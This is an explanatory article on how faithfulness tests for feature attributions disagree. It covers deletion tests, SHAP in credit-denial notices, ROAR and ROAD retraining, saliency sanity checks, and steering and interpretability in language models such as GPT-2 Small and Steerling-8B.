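The choice of altered inputs can reverse which attributions score better on a single test. In the four-feature example F(x) = 3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄ at (1, 1, 1, 2), suppose that removing a feature sets it to 0. If we remove one feature at a time, the full effects of 3, 3, 1 and 4 predict every change exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The SHAP values of 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 4 are wrong by 1.5 for both X₁ and X₂, so their infidelity is 1.125. If we instead remove X₁ and X₂ together, the output falls by 3. The SHAP values predict this exactly, but the full effects predict a fall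 of 6, so their infidelity is 9.

The choice of values used to fill in removed features also affects tests of regional explanations. If the scores were computed for a region of working days, they describe the model's behavior only in that region, so a test that fills in removed features with weekend values would not measure how faithful the scores are.

### Why faithfulness depends on the use

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why the tests might disagree. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, might have made one shared idea precise in different ways, or might be measuring the same quantity with different errors. The tests still disagree when computed exactly, as in the examples above, so measurement error can't explain the disagreement and the tests measure different quantities.

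They conclude that the tests are different ways of making the same incomplete idea precise. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model is accurate, but a list of important features could mean either that the prediction depends on these features or that they are enough to produce it. Only the use of the explanation can settle which is meant. An engineer asking what would happen if a sensor failed needs to know what the prediction depends on, so comprehensiveness is the relevant test. Someone designing a shorter application form needs to know which answers are enough to produce the prediction, which is closer to what sufficiency tests.

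Their case against rival ideas of faithfulness is weaker. They point out that all eight tests judge an explanation by the model's outputs, but their framework admits only tests of this kind. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning instead, so the two sides seem to disagree about the concept itself. Either way, anyone who reports a faithfulness score should say what claim it tests.

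### Reasons for a credit denial

US lending law gives explanations a fairly specific use. Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a consumer must state the "principal reasons" in a notice. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it doesn't require any one method for choosing them. In 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on notices when lenders use complex algorithms, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

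In 2022, Vijayan Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons a lender gives when a machine learning model denies someone credit. They group related features into factors, such as credit history, and compare the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. They use Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and the notice sent to the applicant lists the factors with the largest shares.

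Shanklin and colleagues rewrote this ranking as a faithfulness test. The test switches random groups of the applicant's factors to their reference values, with the same weights that KernelSHAP uses. A notice does well if predicted risk falls more when the test switches more of the factors listed in the notice. The test ranks all possible notices of a given length exactly as the bank's procedure does. The researchers then asked whether the legal setting justifies two of the choices in the test.

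The notice explains why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short. Both considerations fairly clearly favour a reference profile close to the approval threshold. One of the regulation's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration uses a profile at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every predictor.

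Faithfulness is harder to judge when features interact. In one of Shanklin and colleagues' examples, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently of the other features.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
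|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that listed two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that record.

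Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite weakness, because it can leave a real cause of the denial out of the notice. If either a short history or high use of credit were enough to add the full 4, correcting only one would change nothing, so both would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues say that a lender who uses Shapley values should explain why dividing joint effects among factors is the right way to decide which reasons an applicant sees, but they don't choose between the two rankings.

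### Retraining without the top features

All the tests so far query the model with features missing, and the model may respond badly just because such inputs are unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original fall came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

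Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts in favour of the attribution method.

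Hooker and colleagues compared 18 variants of attribution methods on three datasets, repeating the training five times for each setting. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals) were no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of the gradient, did far better than random.

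Many researchers adopted ROAR to test faithfulness, but it evaluates a retrained model rather than the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, and also that accuracy may not fall if other features contain the same information. For example, an attribution that gives the working-day column the top score may be right about the bicycle-hire model, but a model retrained without that column could use weekday and holiday instead, so ROAR would count the attribution as a failure. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR concerns which features matter for accuracy, not for a particular prediction.

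The retrained model can also learn from the shape of the removed area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution removes the object, but leaves a grey patch on the side where it was. The new model can read the answer from the patch, so accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score. In terms of information, with C for the class, M for the mask of removed pixels and x′ for the altered image,

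I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained model can be, and the first term on the right is what the test is meant to measure. The last term is the information about the class that the mask adds when the altered image is already known. If the mask is plainly visible in that image, this term is zero, and everything the mask reveals about the class distorts the result.

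Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which replaces removed pixels with noisy estimates based on nearby pixels, so it is hard to detect which pixels were removed. They found that this made retraining unnecessary and cut computation by up to 99%. It also made the ranking of methods more consistent between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first.

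Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further problem with ROAR that ROAD doesn't solve. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map, yet it usually improved the score in both tests. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates, one type of blur gave a better average result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. These counts don't reflect the size of the differences, some of which were small.

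The likely reason is that deleting pixels according to a blurred map removes solid patches, which destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed and 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed, although neither choice of pixels used the model. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score isn't, by itself, evidence that a map contains more information about the model. ROAR therefore can't show that the original ranking measures faithfulness, though the evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort deletion tests still holds.

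### Randomising the model

Another kind of test checks whether an explanation depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two versions. One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in a single layer at a time. The other trains the network on shuffled labels. The attribution map should change in both cases. For a linear model w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, for example, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation.

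The original results were poor for many popular methods. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM among the methods that appeared not to depend on the model's weights or its training data.

Later work traced several of these failures to the way the tests were run. The original study ignored whether scores were positive or negative, and integrated gradients passes when the signs are kept. The choice of images also matters, because maps from almost any network will outline a digit that is alone on a blank background. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained different networks to recognise each. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the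 object that determined the answer and passed, as did ordinary backpropagation.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give two further reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. The first is that the test rewards noise. The usual measure of similarity between two maps A and B includes the factor

(2·σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c)

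where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and c is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the model and returned fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect result.

The second reason is that a partly randomised network still shares some behaviour with the original. If the output of the lower layers doesn't depend on a patch of grass, randomising the upper layers cannot make the network's output depend on it, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, and randomising a skipped layer can leave the output largely unchanged. In that case the explanation should hardly change either.

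Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient methods when they randomised the weights, but clearly better when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. The sanity checks are still useful for finding a method that gives the same map whatever the model has learned, but a larger change in the map doesn't mean the method is more faithful.

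### Steering features inside a language model

Researchers can also change a model's internal activations instead of removing parts of the input. A sparse autoencoder represents these activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In steering, researchers raise or lower one of these features while the model runs to see how the output changes.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used steering to test SHAP. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, on 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The probe predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive, with 76% accuracy. They calculated SHAP values for the probe's features, then steered 116 of those features one at a time. They measured the effect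 as the change in GPT-2's score for "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

| Scores compared with steering | Rank correlation, size of effect | Rank correlation, direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP values gave some indication of which features had large effects but not of whether those effects were positive or negative, while the probe's weights gave some indication of the sign but not the size. Only the results of 0.256 and 0.410 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

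This is weak evidence against SHAP, partly because the SHAP values explain the probe, while the effects come from GPT-2. The probe may use features that GPT-2 does not use when predicting the next word. In that case, even SHAP values that described the probe perfectly would fail the test.

The other reason is that Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences, with a background of 100 sentences from the same dataset. Because the probe is linear, each SHAP value is proportional to how far the feature's activation is from its background average. Positive and negative values nearly cancel, so the sign of the result depends largely on chance differences between the two samples. We would expect a directional correlation near zero even if every individual SHAP value were right.

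Their results for single sentences fit this interpretation. For each of 100 sentences, they removed features one at a time and compared the effects with the SHAP values for that sentence. Among features active in the sentence, the average directional correlation was 0.14, which is weak but better than the −0.31 for the averaged values.

The researchers also edited sentences to change their sentiment in a known way, then checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features whose activation had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, a changed feature outscored an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, this happened 52% of the time, little better than chance. In this setting, SHAP was much better at detecting added sentiment than removed sentiment. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and the correlations with steering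 were not reliable when the researchers tested random samples of 20 features.

### Training models for valid explanations

One remedy for a model that responds unpredictably to missing features is to train it on inputs with features missing. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. The team includes Julius Adebayo, who led the sanity-check study.

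Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, is that its scores predict the effect of a change to the input to within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, is that the change is of a kind the model was trained on. Blanking out a word fails the validity condition for most language models. Steerling-8B, however, was trained to fill in text in which a special mask token had replaced a random share of the words. The mask token therefore has a learned meaning, "no information at this position", and can serve as the baseline for integrated gradients.

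They also changed the model so that, just before the final step, it rewrites its internal state as a sum of three parts: about 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, a larger set of unlabelled concepts that it learned on its own, and a remainder. The final step is linear, so the score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

After training, the two sets of concepts accounted for 88% of the total size of these contributions, but this includes the unlabelled concepts, so the share that people can read is smaller. A language model rated how well the labelled concepts matched their most strongly associated words, and the average rating was 3.8 out of 5. In smaller-scale training runs, the interpretability measures generally improved with more computation.

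Making a model interpretable seems to reduce its ability moderately. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability. Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison in smaller runs, training models with and without the concept layer. They found that the layer's effect on performance was small and did not grow with scale.

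Steering also worked better after the model was trained to respond to it. After the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered towards them. The researchers then added short phases of training with steering. The average rating for how clearly a concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the rating for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. They made other changes to the training at the same time, but a smaller experiment that added only the steering phases also improved both ratings.

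The case for the input scores is less complete than for the concepts. Training makes the mask familiar, but integrated gradients also passes through points halfway between the mask and a real word, which don't occur in training. The method also divides the effects of interactions between words among their scores, so a word's score need not equal the effect of masking that word alone, and validity doesn't guarantee agreement. The four measures of interpretability that Madsen and colleagues track all concern concepts, so they don't show how well the input scores meet the agreement condition. Steerling-8B would be a good model for testing this, because one could mask each word in turn and compare the change in the output with the word's score without using unfamiliar inputs.
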